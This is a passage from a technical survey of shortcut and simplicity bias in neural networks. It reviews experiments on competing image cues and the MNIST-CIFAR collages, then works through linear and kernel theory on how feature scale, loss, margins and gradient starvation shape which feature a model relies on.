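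Their explanation for the ranking is that simple cues correspond to more settings of the weights. It draws on earlier theoretical work, which bounds the probability that random weights produce a function f by roughly

p(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b)

where K(f) approximates the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b are constants. If a is 1, ten extra bits of description lower the bound by a factor of about a thousand. Nobody can compute the shortest description exactly, so Scimeca and colleagues trained versions of the ResNet with different numbers of channels on each cue separately. As a substitute for K they took the number of parameters in the smallest version that got less than 1% of the training examples wrong.

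They also estimated how large a region of weight space leads to each cue. They trained a network on data in which only one cue predicted the label, moved its weights a certain distance in a random direction, and retrained it for 50 epochs on the ambiguous data. Networks that had followed colour returned to it even after a large move, while those that had followed shape, scale or orientation shifted towards colour as the moves grew larger.

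| Cue | Parameters needed | Rank in the ResNet's preference | Rank by size of region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| Scale | 4,600 | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | 17,600 | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 | 4 | 4 |

The measures agree on how colour and orientation rank, whose parameter counts differ by a factor of more than 200, but they rank scale and shape in opposite orders. The argument is also somewhat circular. The parameter count depends on which cues gradient descent can fit in a small network, so a cue that is merely hard to learn will look complex. The retraining test similarly measures where training leads, which is close to the preference it is meant to explain. The bound is an upper limit for weights drawn at random, and it does not account for gradient descent starting at a particular point and moving towards some solutions faster than others.

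Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, also use description length, but they include the amount of data. In their theory, a learner minimizes the bits needed to describe its rule plus the bits needed to describe the labels given that rule. Suppose a shortcut is right 90% of the time and a more complex core feature is always right. Correcting the shortcut's errors takes about 0.47 bits per example. If the core rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe, it gives a shorter total description after about 2,100 examples. They report that networks on a partly synthetic benchmark moved through the same sequence of features as an optimal compressor.

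When both cues predict the label perfectly, a rule based on either one makes no errors, so the theory favours the simpler rule however much data there is. It therefore predicts that, in the experiments with perfectly redundant cues, more pictures of the same kind would not have made the networks rely on shape instead of colour.

### Digits joined to photographs

In the experiments so far, the losing cue was a simple property of a simple object. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested a natural image against a much easier cue. They made 50,000 training pictures by placing handwritten digits from MNIST above photographs from CIFAR-10. One class has zeros above cars, and the other has ones above trucks. Each half is 32 × 32 pixels, so neither has an advantage in area.

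Four convolutional architectures all reached 100% accuracy. To find out which half of the picture the networks relied on, Shah and colleagues replaced one half of each test picture with the same half from a randomly chosen picture. Replacing the car or truck changed neither the networks' accuracy nor the distribution of their output scores. Replacing the digit reduced accuracy to chance. In another test, they looked for a single small perturbation that would make a network misclassify most pictures. For one architecture, 99.3% of the perturbation they found fell on the digits.

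Later work has found the same reliance on the digits. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) reports accuracies of about 48% with random digits and 99.9% with random photographs, both for ordinary training and for the regularizer it studies. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) reports that networks trained on a ten-class version also relied mainly on the digits. It finds signs that these networks lost useful random features they had at the start of training, much as AlexNet lost access to shape.

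The two halves are equally predictive because each one determines the label, but the digit is easier to generalize from. GoogLeNet, one of the four architectures, reached 95.4% accuracy when Shah and colleagues trained it on the cars and trucks alone. The difference justifies some preference for the digit, but not ignoring the photograph completely. Using the photograph as well would add little to accuracy on ordinary test pictures, though, because the digit already brings it to 100%.

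A network whose decisions don't depend on the photographs could still contain information about them. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, looked for this information in the weights of a four-layer fully connected network. He decomposed each weight matrix into singular vectors, which are directions ranked by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. After ordinary training, the two strongest directions in the first layer looked like detectors for the two digits, and the part of the layer that receives the photographs contained little signal.

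Yunis then retrained the network from new random weights, but prevented every layer from using the three strongest input directions of the previous round. He repeated this many times, with 2,000 epochs per round. To measure how much the network relied on each half of the picture, he swapped that half of each test picture with the same half of a picture from the other class. This test is harsher than the random replacement of Shah and colleagues, which leaves the right digit class in place half of the time. In the early rounds, swapping the digits caused errors on nearly 100% of the pictures, while swapping the photographs had no effect. In later rounds, swapping the photographs caused errors on more than 60% of the pictures.

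The same kind of network, trained on the same data, can therefore learn to use the photographs, so its initial failure to do so was not due to a lack of capacity. Two other changes did not have this effect: treating each weight matrix as a single long vector when blocking old directions, and using Muon, an optimizer that gives more weight to weak directions. Validation error was also higher in the rounds where the network used the photographs more, as expected with a less reliable cue.

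Yunis tested decodability separately by training a linear classifier to tell cars from trucks using the middle layers of five networks together. It reached 65.1% on networks from early rounds and 69.3% on networks from late rounds, with uncertainties of 0.5 and 3.9 points, so the two ranges just overlap. The comparison doesn't include an untrained network, and random layers preserve a good deal of information about their input, so the 65.1% doesn't establish that ordinary training taught the networks anything about cars and trucks.

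The collages by Shah and colleagues test whether a network uses the photographs, whereas Yunis's linear classifier tests only whether they are decodable. A feature can be decodable without the network using it, as in the two-part images of Kirichenko and colleagues.

Looking at the strongest directions, as Yunis did in the first layer, is a different test, and it can miss features that a network uses. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to report both an easy feature, the value of one of 32 binary inputs, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. When they plotted the two directions in which one network's last hidden layer varied most, they saw two clusters that depended only on the easy feature, although the network reported both features correctly.

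Lampinen and colleagues measured this dominance by how much of the variance in the hidden units' activity each feature's value could explain. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard one. The easy feature explained more of the variance partly because a network can encode a hard feature in many ways. The gap between the two features disappeared when they trained the hard feature first and counted every pattern of its four inputs as part of it. They found broadly similar biases in image networks and transformers, although some combinations of architecture, optimizer and task weakened or reversed them.

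### Where size, decodability and coarseness agree

Hermann and Lampinen found that networks relied on colour over shape and shape over texture, while Wolff and Wolff found no ranking among these types of feature. Differences in the pictures probably explain the disagreement. Wolff and Wolff used a coloured disc and a plus sign as separate objects, and each could be any size. In Hermann and Lampinen's pictures, colour, shape and texture belonged to one object. The colour filled the object's whole surface, while the shape was apparent mainly from its outline, so colour had an advantage in area that Hermann and Lampinen did not remove.

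Another candidate is the coarseness of the cue. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, in which low frequencies carry the broad patches and high frequencies carry the fine detail. The lowest frequency is the total brightness in each colour channel. For one object on a black background, these totals are enough to tell its colour and, if the colour is known, roughly its size. Rotating the object hardly changes them. This fits the ranking of Scimeca and colleagues, in which colour and scale came first and orientation last. It also explains why an untrained network might make colour easy to decode, since random filters and averaging preserve a sum over pixels better than the arrangement of an outline.

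The table compares the main tests of competing cues. The area and coarseness entries follow from how the experimenters built the images, not from measurements in the papers.

| Contest | Favoured cue | Larger area | Coarser | More decodable before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large circle, small square | Circle | Circle | Circle | Not reported |
| Colour, shape | Colour | Colour | Colour | Colour |
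| Shape, texture | Shape | Texture | Shape | Shape |
| Colour, orientation | Colour | Colour | Colour | Not reported |
| Digit, photograph | Digit | Equal | Unclear | Not reported |

Most rows can't distinguish the explanations, because the favoured cue has every known advantage. The contest between shape and texture is more informative. The texture filled the whole object, and its pattern was recognizable within any region of 10 × 10 pixels, but shape was more decodable after training. Area alone would have predicted the opposite. However, this row only compares decodability before and after training, not which cue the network used to make decisions. The experiments on ImageNet networks did measure decisions, and those networks usually followed texture over shape until Wolff and Wolff removed the textured background. But they had learned from photographs in which nobody had made the two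 cues equally predictive.

The collages show that a cue can dominate without covering more pixels. They also provide some evidence on whether a preference for low frequencies determines which cue dominates. As Yunis blocked more directions, the first layer's patterns on the digit half changed from whole digits to increasingly fine curves. The network came to rely heavily on the photographs only after that, so it used fine detail in the digits before it used even the coarse content of the photographs. A preference for low frequencies may explain the order in which the network uses features within one half, but it doesn't explain the choice between the halves, unless the coarse content of the photographs is nearly useless for telling cars from trucks.

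Initial decodability has the best record in the table, but experimenters have measured it in only two of the five contests. Wolff and Wolff's design would allow a sharper test. Someone could decode each of the ten features from the untrained ResNet-18 at every size, then choose sizes at which a large texture and a small colour patch are equally decodable. If the network still preferred the larger feature after training, size would matter in a way that initial decodability doesn't capture.

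## Theory of linear models: when scale alone decides

Size, coarseness and decodability tend to go together in images, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of scale, but one can calculate this effect exactly in a linear model. A linear model relies equally on a large and a small feature only under certain conditions on the data, the loss and the length of training. When these conditions fail, it relies more on the larger feature, in some cases permanently. Scale can therefore matter without nonlinear units, even though the linear networks that Hermann and colleagues trained on synthetic vectors showed hardly any shortcut bias.

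### Speed and destination under squared loss

The input has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂. Each is a latent z_i multiplied by a scale a_i, so x_i = a_i·z_i. Each latent equals the label times a mean μ_i, plus independent noise with variance 1. A linear model outputs v₁x₁ + v₂x₂, which equals u₁z₁ + u₂z₂ with u_i = a_i·v_i. The ratio of u₁ to u₂ determines how much the model's decisions depend on each latent, whatever the units of the input.

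Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Under squared loss, ½(f(x) − y)² averaged over the data, the weight v_i changes at a rate equal to the average of (y − f(x))·x_i. The average of y·z_i is μ_i, and the average of f(x)·z_i is u_i + μ_i·M, where M = μ₁u₁ + μ₂u₂ is the model's average margin. Putting these together gives

du_i/dt = a_i² · (μ_i·(1 − M) − u_i)

Scaling up an input increases both the gradient on its weight and the effect of any change in that weight on the output.

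If all weights start at zero, u_i at first grows in proportion to a_i²μ_i. Training stops when the expression in the large brackets is zero for both latents, which happens at u_i = μ_i/(1 + μ₁² + μ₂²). The scale has dropped out. With a scale ratio of 4 and equal means, the weights therefore have a ratio of 16 to 1 early in training and 1 to 1 at the end. On the probe grid, this corresponds to a reliance of about 0.94 falling to 0. (This is a calculation from the equation above, not a result from one of the papers.)

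If both features have a predictivity of 0.9, so that μ is about 1.28, the weight on the larger feature between these points rises quickly to 0.45 and then falls to 0.30 as the smaller feature contributes more to the prediction. The ratio is still 7 to 1 at the peak, and it takes more than five times as long to fall to 2 to 1.

A larger learning rate can't remove this delay, because the larger feature limits the step size at which training stays stable. Suppose the scale ratio is 64 and the noise in the two latents has a correlation of 0.6, as in the vector experiments. Even at the largest stable step size, the remaining difference between the two weights takes about 7,000 steps to shrink by a factor of 2.7. Networks with hidden layers learn at different speeds, so this number doesn't apply directly to them, but the example shows how a model can look biased simply because training ended too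 soon.

Weight decay makes part of the preference permanent. A larger feature produces the same u_i with a smaller input weight, so penalizing the input weights amounts to penalizing u_i²/a_i². In the example with a scale ratio of 4, a penalty of ½(v₁² + v₂²) changes the final ratio from 1:1 to about 1.9:1.

### Data that a linear model can separate

The final weights above were equal because the noise made each latent informative on its own. Without noise, the training set contains only two distinct points, the scaled mean (a₁μ₁, a₂μ₂) for the positive class and its mirror image for the negative class. Every gradient is parallel to the scaled mean, so the ratio stays at 16 to 1 throughout training under both squared loss and cross-entropy. Many weight vectors fit the two points equally well, and gradient descent from zero reaches the shortest one.

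With a small amount of noise, the ratio under squared loss eventually reaches 1 to 1, but the time this takes is roughly inversely proportional to the noise variance.

The two-point case is close to the one Hermann and colleagues analyse in their theory, which assumes the noise is small. Their formula for the function a linear network learns gives latent i a weight proportional to a_i²μ_i, so the ratio of the weights is again 16 to 1. They still prove that linear networks are unbiased, because they define bias by how sensitive the learned function is to changes in each feature's scale, not by these weights. In their experiments, the noise had a variance of 1, and the linear networks were unbiased in a different sense, in that their decisions were close to neutral.

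With more than two data points, the solution depends on the loss. When some linear boundary classifies every training example correctly, gradient descent on cross-entropy turns the weights towards the maximum-margin solution, which is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Only the examples closest to the boundary constrain this vector, and a larger feature again provides the same margin with a smaller weight.

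Suppose each latent equals the label times an independent random number between 0.5 and 1.5. Both features are perfectly predictive, and the hardest examples have both numbers near 0.5. The shortest vector that gives these examples enough margin has u₁ and u₂ in a ratio of 16 to 1, however many examples there are. Squared loss on the same data gives a ratio of 1 to 1. If the classes overlap, cross-entropy is neutral too, because its optimum is the true log-odds of the label. For noise of variance 1, the log-odds are 2(μ₁z₁ + μ₂z₂).

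The table collects these calculations for a scale ratio of 4 and equal means.

| Data | Loss | Stage of training | Ratio of latent weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping classes | Squared | First steps | 16 : 1 |
| Overlapping classes | Squared | Convergence | 1 : 1 |
| Overlapping classes, with weight decay | Squared | Convergence | 1.9 : 1 |
| Overlapping classes | Cross-entropy | Convergence | 1 : 1 |
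| Two points, no noise | Either | Throughout | 16 : 1 |
| Separable, bounded noise | Squared | Convergence | 1 : 1 |
| Separable, bounded noise | Cross-entropy | Convergence | 16 : 1 |

The linear networks showed almost no bias in the vector experiments, but those experiments used squared loss on overlapping classes, and their inputs contained only the two latents. This is one of the neutral cases, so the result may not extend to linear models trained with cross-entropy on separable data.

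### Why exceptions don't always help

In the simplest case, a linear model abandons the larger feature if some training examples contradict it. Suppose the core feature equals the label and the shortcut is +4 or −4, agreeing in sign with the label most of the time. There are then four distinct points, and classifying the exceptions correctly requires the core feature's contribution to outweigh the shortcut's. The maximum-margin classifier gives the shortcut a weight of exactly zero, whatever its scale.

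Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, ask why real classifiers rely on shortcuts even when the core feature predicts the label perfectly. They study tasks that should be easy. The core feature fully determines the label and has the same distribution in training and testing. The shortcut takes only two values in training and is independent of the core feature within each class. The two features are already separate parts of the input, so the model doesn't have to disentangle them.

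Linear classifiers still fail on such tasks. In one experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues used a linear classifier to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. They passed each picture through a wide layer of random ReLU units, which made the classes linearly separable, and appended one number as a shortcut. The more often the shortcut agreed with the label in training, the worse the maximum-margin classifier did on test data where the shortcut always disagreed with the label.

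They trace such failures to two kinds of skew that a correlated shortcut introduces into the data, one geometric and one statistical, and report that linear classifiers rely on the shortcut in easy tasks only if at least one is present. The geometric skew concerns the positions of the examples, so it affects the maximum-margin solution itself. The statistical skew concerns how many examples each group contains, which can matter when training stops before reaching that solution. In the four-point case, if the shortcut agrees with the label 90% of the time, its contribution to the output after the first step is 12.8 times that of the core feature, even though the eventual solution ignores the shortcut.

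### Large margins and memorized exceptions

Real inputs have many dimensions besides the two features, and Puli and colleagues show that the extra dimensions can keep a linear model relying on the shortcut permanently. Their input consists of a shortcut scaled by a factor B, a core feature equal to the label, and many coordinates of noise. They trained a linear model with cross-entropy on 1,000 examples with 300 coordinates each and B = 10. The shortcut agreed with the label 90% of the time in the training data and 10% of the time in the test data.

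The model classified every training example correctly, but its test accuracy was below 40% even after 50,000 passes through the data. By then the training loss was around 10⁻⁹, so unfinished training is an unlikely explanation. Accuracy was about 90% on new examples where the shortcut was right and about 30% on those where it was wrong. The model had used the shortcut for most of the training set and memorized the exceptions by their noise.

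Memorizing is easy in high dimensions. Suppose a model's weights on the noise are a small multiple γ of the sum of the exceptions' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. Each exception's margin rises by about γ times the number of noise coordinates, because the sum includes its own noise vector. The margins of other examples shift randomly, by an amount that grows with the square root of the number of coordinates. With 298 noise coordinates and 100 exceptions, the gain is about 298γ and the typical random shift is about 173γ. The gap widens with more coordinates, so the model can correct its exceptions without spoiling its predictions on the other examples.

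Puli and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature when the shortcut's scale is large enough, fewer than a tenth of the examples are exceptions, and the noise has enough dimensions for the number of exceptions. The result also covers models with fewer weights than training examples. The theorem leaves some constants unspecified, so it can't be used to calculate how large the shortcut's scale must be in a particular dataset.

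This effect is stronger than a preference between equally predictive features, because the core feature in this task predicts the label perfectly and the shortcut doesn't. The effect also depends on the noise coordinates. Without them, the inputs are just the four points from before, and the maximum-margin classifier for those points ignores the shortcut.

### Gradient starvation

A different explanation focuses on the error that remains after a model has learned one feature. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) considers a class in which one feature is present in every example and another in only some. Once the network detects the common feature, the examples containing both produce little gradient, so the network learns the rarer feature more slowly, an effect the paper calls *gradient starvation*.

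Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extend the idea from how often a feature occurs to how strong it is. They work in the kernel regime, where the network's output is a linear function of its weights. Let q_i be the size of the loss's slope on training example i, which shrinks as the margin grows. With cross-entropy and weight decay of strength λ, they find the trained model by following the equation

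dq/dt = η · ( log((1 − q)/q) − (1/λ)·K·q )

to its resting point. Here η is a learning rate, q lists the slopes for all the examples, and K contains the NTK similarity of every pair of examples, with a minus sign if their labels differ. The path of q differs from the path of ordinary training, but both end at the same solution.

Pezeshki and colleagues define features as the independent directions of K. Each direction's eigenvalue measures how much of the similarity between examples comes from that direction, and its square root is the feature's strength. If K has nonzero entries off its diagonal, learning one example changes how much another contributes to the gradient. One feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the trained model's response to the second. They prove that starvation occurs between two features of unequal strength when each example contains mostly one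 feature and a little of the other.

They illustrate it with two training examples in which the features are mixed in proportions of 0.8 and 0.6. The weaker feature's strength stays at 2. As the stronger feature's strength increases from 2 to 6, the response to it rises and the response to the weaker one falls. If λ is 1, solving their equation gives a rise from 1.46 to 3.62 and a fall from 0.21 to 0.16, so the weaker feature loses about a quarter of its response.

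Hermann and colleagues object that strength defined this way mixes predictivity with availability. A direction of K can be strong because it is large in the input or because it occurs consistently across examples, so the theorem alone doesn't establish that scale is the cause.

Starvation in this sense also depends on the loss. In the squared-loss calculation without weight decay, the final weight on the small latent doesn't depend on the scale of the large one. Pezeshki and colleagues suspect that this lack of starvation is why some models trained with squared loss are more robust.

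Whether the first feature a network learns can separate the classes on its own matters more than how much sooner the network learns it. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network with 500 hidden units on points in a plane arranged in two interlocking crescents. When the crescents overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network learned a curved boundary that used both axes. After a small shift made a straight boundary sufficient, the network ignored the vertical axis. Longer training, weight decay and switching to the Adam optimizer did not restore the curved boundary.

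### Controlling the margin

Both explanations lead to the same remedy, which is to stop the model from growing more confident on examples it already classifies correctly. Pezeshki and colleagues replace the penalty on the weights with a penalty on the outputs, (λ/2)·f(x)², and call this spectral decoupling. K then drops out of their equation, and every example satisfies the same condition, log((1 − q)/q) = q/λ. All examples therefore end with the same margin if the network can set each output freely.

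In the linear task that Puli and colleagues study, a model that gives all examples the same margin can't use the shortcut, because the shortcut would raise the margin on most examples and lower it on the exceptions. If there are more examples than weights, the only solution with equal margins uses the core feature alone. The researchers use the term "margin control" for losses that favour equal margins, and they test four, including spectral decoupling. Each loss falls as the margin grows to a certain point, then rises as the margin grows further.

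They argue that equal margins explain the success of spectral decoupling better than starvation does. The theorem on starvation assumes a particular pattern of similarities between examples. Their linear task violates this assumption, yet spectral decoupling still works on it.

On photographs, the benefit of spectral decoupling depends heavily on the comparison. Pezeshki and colleagues trained networks to recognize blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which blond men are rare. Accuracy on the worst combination of hair colour and gender was 40% with cross-entropy and 83% with a version of spectral decoupling with four tuned settings. When Puli and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay for cross-entropy as well, it reached 73%, and spectral decoupling reached 81%. Each of Puli and colleagues' figures averages only two runs, and the cross-entropy results varied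 by more than nine points.

Much of the original gap may thus reflect tuning. Puli and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate and weight decay could change ordinary training's worst-group accuracy on CelebA by more than 20 points. They suggest that large values of both keep margins from growing, which would make ordinary training behave like margin control. When they chose settings without information about the groups, ordinary training fell to 58%, while the four margin-control losses reached 70% to 77%.

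### A preference that survives margin control

Lim and colleagues dispute that large margins are the main cause. In their clustered data, the shortcut holds in the large clusters, and a linear network favours the directions of those clusters. It does so even under squared loss, which does not increase margins without limit.

Their analysis separates how fast the network learns a direction from how much it relies on that direction in the end. In the earlier example with perpendicular centres, the final weight on a cluster's direction was π·m/(σ² + π·m²), where π is the cluster's share of the data and m is its distance from the origin. The denominator is also the kernel's eigenvalue for that direction, which sets the speed of learning. For σ² = 0.25 and m = 1, the eigenvalue is 0.70 for a cluster with 45% of the data and 0.30 for one with 5%.

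Increasing a feature's scale can make it faster to learn while reducing its final weight. Moving the large cluster from m = 1 to m = 2 raises its eigenvalue from 0.70 to 2.05 but lowers its weight from 0.64 to 0.44. Lim and colleagues list this as a limitation, because a quickly learned feature need not have a large weight. However, the smaller weight multiplies a larger input, so the model's output at the cluster's centre rises from 0.64 to 0.88. By that measure, the cluster has more influence at m = 2.

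The value of m also reflects more than availability. The noise in these clusters has a fixed size in the input, so moving a centre outwards makes its class easier to tell from the others. Amplification in the vector experiments does not have this effect.

To test the margin explanation directly, Lim and colleagues consider a very strong penalty on the outputs. They prove that as the penalty grows, the relative weights approach those from squared loss. A strong penalty keeps all outputs near zero, where cross-entropy is almost a straight line with a slope of one half. Adding λ/2 times the squared output to that line gives, apart from a constant, a squared loss whose target is the label divided by 2λ. Rescaling the labels this way does not change the boundary. In a test with four clusters in a plane, the boundary of a two-layer ReLU network also moved to the squared-loss position once λ reached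 1. Squared loss does not remove the preference for large clusters, so strong margin control does not remove it either.

This doesn't contradict the theorem of Puli and colleagues, because the two analyses make different assumptions about noise. The core feature in Puli's task equals the label exactly, so a model can give every example the same margin by using that feature alone, and minimizing squared loss would lead to that solution as well. In Lim's data, examples vary within each cluster, and no linear function gives them all the same output. Training therefore has to trade off errors across examples, and large clusters carry more weight. This effect of cluster size disappears as the variance within clusters goes to zero.

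Part of this preference is justified. When clusters overlap, the statistically optimal boundary between a large cluster and a small one lies closer to the small one. With shares of 45% and 5%, centres in perpendicular directions at distance 1 from the origin, and σ² = 0.25, the optimal boundary lies 0.39 from the midpoint between the centres, more than half of the way to the small cluster's centre. With σ² = 0.0025, the shift is only 0.004. The optimal boundary therefore depends on variance in much the same way as the trained one. Lim and colleagues don't subtract this optimum, so their formulas describe reliance rather than shortcut bias and don't show how much of the reliance is excessive.

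### Which preferences need no nonlinearity

ReLUs aren't needed to explain why a network relies more on a large feature early in training, because a linear model trained by gradient descent does too. The linear model also keeps relying more on the larger-scale feature when two features agree perfectly, or when there are a few exceptions that are easy to memorize. Models without nonlinear units can also favor large groups.

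These results may apply to some of the experiments on images. Where colour and shape agreed on every training picture, there were no exceptions to steer a network away from the cue it had learned first. A linear model of the pixels can't recognize a shape in varying positions, but the network's output layer is a linear model of the last hidden layer. If colour is larger or more consistent in that hidden layer when training starts, the output layer could come to rely on it for the reasons above. That would fit the finding that colour was easier to decode than shape before training, although it doesn't explain why the hidden layers make colour so easy to decode.

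Linear theory can't explain the preference for shallow features over nested ones, or for short parities over long ones, because a linear model can't compute the harder feature.

The bias of ReLU networks on matched synthetic vectors is the hardest case to explain. The data were noisy and the loss was squared, so a linear model would end with equal weights. The optimal classifier also favors no feature over another, and a ReLU network can approximate it. The bias must therefore come from stopping training too early, from training getting stuck at a suboptimal solution, or from the limited number of examples. With 3,200 examples, a ReLU network might bend its boundary around individual exceptions, much as the linear model in Puli and colleagues' work used noise to memorize them. Training on fresh examples in every batch would rule out memorization, and training until the boundary stopped moving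 would rule out an early stop.

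## Kernel theory of wide ReLU networks: what the availability theorem proves

Hermann and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for the bias of ReLU networks on matched synthetic vectors. They derive a bias towards the more available feature in very wide ReLU networks but not in linear ones, and conclude that a shortcut bias is inevitable in a ReLU network with one hidden layer. The algebra is correct, but the quantity in the proof differs from reliance measured on incongruent probes. The result also depends on coding the labels as 0 and 1. With labels of −1 and +1, the same theory predicts that the ReLU network and the linear network learn the same function.

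### The assumptions

The theorem covers networks with two layers and so many hidden units that training amounts to regression with a fixed kernel. The kernel k(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are. For a linear network it is the dot product x·x′. For a ReLU network, Hermann and colleagues use

k(x, x′) = |x|·|x′|·h(u), with h(u) = (1/π)·(u·(π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²))

Here |x| is the length of x, and u is the cosine of the angle between the two inputs. The function h equals 1 for inputs in the same direction, about 0.32 for perpendicular inputs and 0 for inputs in opposite directions. The formula contains no bias terms.

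Hermann and colleagues also assume that the noise in the latents shrinks to zero, so each class collapses to its mean. If feature i has scale a_i and latent mean μ_i, the positive class becomes the single point P = (a₁μ₁, a₂μ₂) and the negative class becomes −P. Any average over the data is then an average over these two points.

They also replace h with a quadratic, ĥ(u) = (815/3072)·(1 + u)², to get formulas they can solve. The constant minimizes the squared error over the interval from u = −1 to u = 1. The fit is close but not exact, since ĥ(1) is 1.06 instead of 1 and ĥ(0) is 0.27 instead of 0.32.

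Their first two theorems give the eigenfunctions of each kernel. An eigenfunction is a function that keeps its shape when one averages it over the data with the kernel as the weighting, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the averaging multiplies it. A kernel method can learn only combinations of eigenfunctions with nonzero eigenvalues. The linear kernel has one:

φ_odd(x) = (P·x)/|P|², with eigenvalue |P|²

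The approximate ReLU kernel has two. One is the same φ_odd, and the other is

φ_even(x) = (|x|/|P|)·(1 + u²)/2

where u is now the cosine of the angle between x and P. Both have the eigenvalue (815/1536)·|P|², so gradient descent learns them at the same speed. The names describe what happens when x changes sign: φ_odd changes sign too, while φ_even stays the same. At the two data points, φ_odd equals +1 and −1, and φ_even equals 1 at both.

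The last assumption is that the positive class has the label 1 and the negative class the label 0. The best combination of the two eigenfunctions for these labels is

f(x) = ½·φ_even(x) + ½·φ_odd(x) = (|x|/|P|)·(1 + u)²/4

which equals 1 at P and 0 at −P, as it should. The linear network has only φ_odd, so its best function is ½·φ_odd, with outputs of ½ and −½. It can't fit the labels exactly, because a linear function without a constant always takes opposite values at opposite points.

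### Alignment and sensitivity

To test for bias, Hermann and colleagues ask how much the learned function changes when someone rescales a feature. They multiply feature 1 by b₁ and feature 2 by b₂, which moves the positive mean from P to P′ = (b₁a₁μ₁, b₂a₂μ₂), and define a modified function

g(x) = ½·Σ φ_i(x)·φ_i(P′)

where the sum runs over the kernel's eigenfunctions. This isn't quite the function a network would learn from the rescaled data, since it keeps the eigenfunctions of the original data and changes only the coefficients.

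The alignment γ is the cosine similarity between f and g, which is the average of f·g over the original data divided by the product of their root mean squares. It equals 1 when one function is a positive multiple of the other on these data. The sensitivity ζ_i is a derivative of γ with respect to b_i, taken at b₁ = b₂ = 1. Hermann and colleagues interpret ζ_i as how much the model relies on feature i. They compare |ζ₁| and |ζ₂| at the lowest order of derivative where the two differ, and call a model unbiased if the two are equal at every order.

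The third theorem states that in a linear network |ζ₁| and |ζ₂| are equal at every order, whatever the scales. The fourth states that in a ReLU network they are equal up to the eighth derivative, and that at the ninth

|ζ₁| − |ζ₂| = (5670/|P|¹⁸)·(a₁a₂μ₁μ₂)⁸·(a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²)

The sign depends only on the last factor, so the network is "more sensitive" to the feature with the larger product of scale and mean. If the means are equal, that is always the feature with the larger scale.

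When the predictivities differ, the formula gives exactly how much larger the less predictive feature's scale must be for it to overtake the other. A shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 would overtake a core feature with a predictivity of 0.9 once its scale was 1.24 times as large. Hermann and colleagues compare theory and experiment only in general terms, noting that availability can override predictivity in both.

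### A shorter derivation

The ninth derivative looks mysterious, but a little geometry explains it. (The derivation and the calculations that follow from it are not in the paper, though they reproduce its formula.) Let θ be the angle between P and P′, and let r be the ratio of their lengths. At the two data points, f equals 1 and 0. Inserting P′ into the eigenfunctions shows that g equals r(1 + cos θ)²/4 at P and r(1 − cos θ)²/4 at −P. The cosine similarity between these two pairs of values is

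γ = 1/√(1 + tan⁸(θ/2))

The length ratio r cancels, so alignment depends only on how far the rescaling turns the vector P. For small angles, 1 − γ is about θ⁸/512, which is why the first seven derivatives are zero.

To compare the features, let q₁ = a₁²μ₁²/|P|² and q₂ = a₂²μ₂²/|P|², the shares of the two features in the squared length of P. Multiplying feature 1 by 1 + ε turns P by approximately ε·√(q₁q₂)·(1 − εq₁), which gives

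1 − γ ≈ (q₁q₂)⁴/512 · (ε⁸ − 8q₁ε⁹)

The ε⁸ term is the same for both features, but the ε⁹ term differs because it contains the feature's own share. Its coefficient gives a ninth derivative of 5670·q₁·(q₁q₂)⁴ for feature 1, and subtracting the corresponding expression for feature 2 yields the fourth theorem, including the constant 5670.

### More sensitive to reductions, less sensitive to increases

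The coefficient of the ε⁹ term has the opposite sign from that of the ε⁸ term, so the ε⁹ term reduces the change in the function when ε is positive and increases it when ε is negative. This effect is larger for the stronger feature. Amplifying the stronger feature therefore alters the learned function less than amplifying the weaker one by the same factor. The theorem's interpretation suggests the opposite order, which holds only when the features are reduced. Comparing absolute values of ζ hides this difference between amplification and reduction.

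Suppose both scales are 1 and the means are 2 and 1, so that P = (2, 1).

| Change | P′ | Angle from P | 1 − γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the stronger feature | (4, 1) | 12.5° | 0.00000001 |
| Double the weaker feature | (2, 2) | 18.4° | 0.00000024 |
| Halve the stronger feature | (1, 1) | 18.4° | 0.00000024 |
| Halve the weaker feature | (2, ½) | 12.5° | 0.00000001 |

Doubling one feature turns P exactly as far as halving the other, because the two results differ only in length. So the feature that appears to matter more when increased must appear to matter less when reduced.

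The ninth-order difference depends on how one measures a change of scale. Alignment depends on b₁ and b₂ only through their ratio. If one takes derivatives with respect to the logarithms of b₁ and b₂, so that doubling and halving are steps of equal size, each derivative has the same absolute value for both features. By the paper's criterion, the ReLU network would then be unbiased. The effect in the table is also extremely small, since doubling either feature changes the alignment by less than one part in four million.

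### Unbiased does not mean equal reliance

The third theorem holds because the linear kernel has a single eigenfunction on this data. This makes f and g multiples of the same function, so their alignment can't change as long as P and P′ point in roughly the same direction. The theorem doesn't require any balance between the features, so a linear network that weights the two latents 16 to 1, as in the earlier noiseless example, still counts as unbiased.

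Alignment also can't detect a preference that shows only on incongruent probes, because it compares f and g only at P and −P, where both features point to the same label. For example, when P = (4, 1), a probe with latents +1 and −1 is the input (4, −1). On this probe, the linear network's output is positive and the ReLU network's is 0.89, well above its midpoint of ½. On the opposite probe, (−4, 1), the ReLU network's output is 0.003. Both networks therefore follow the larger feature, although only one of them counts as biased.

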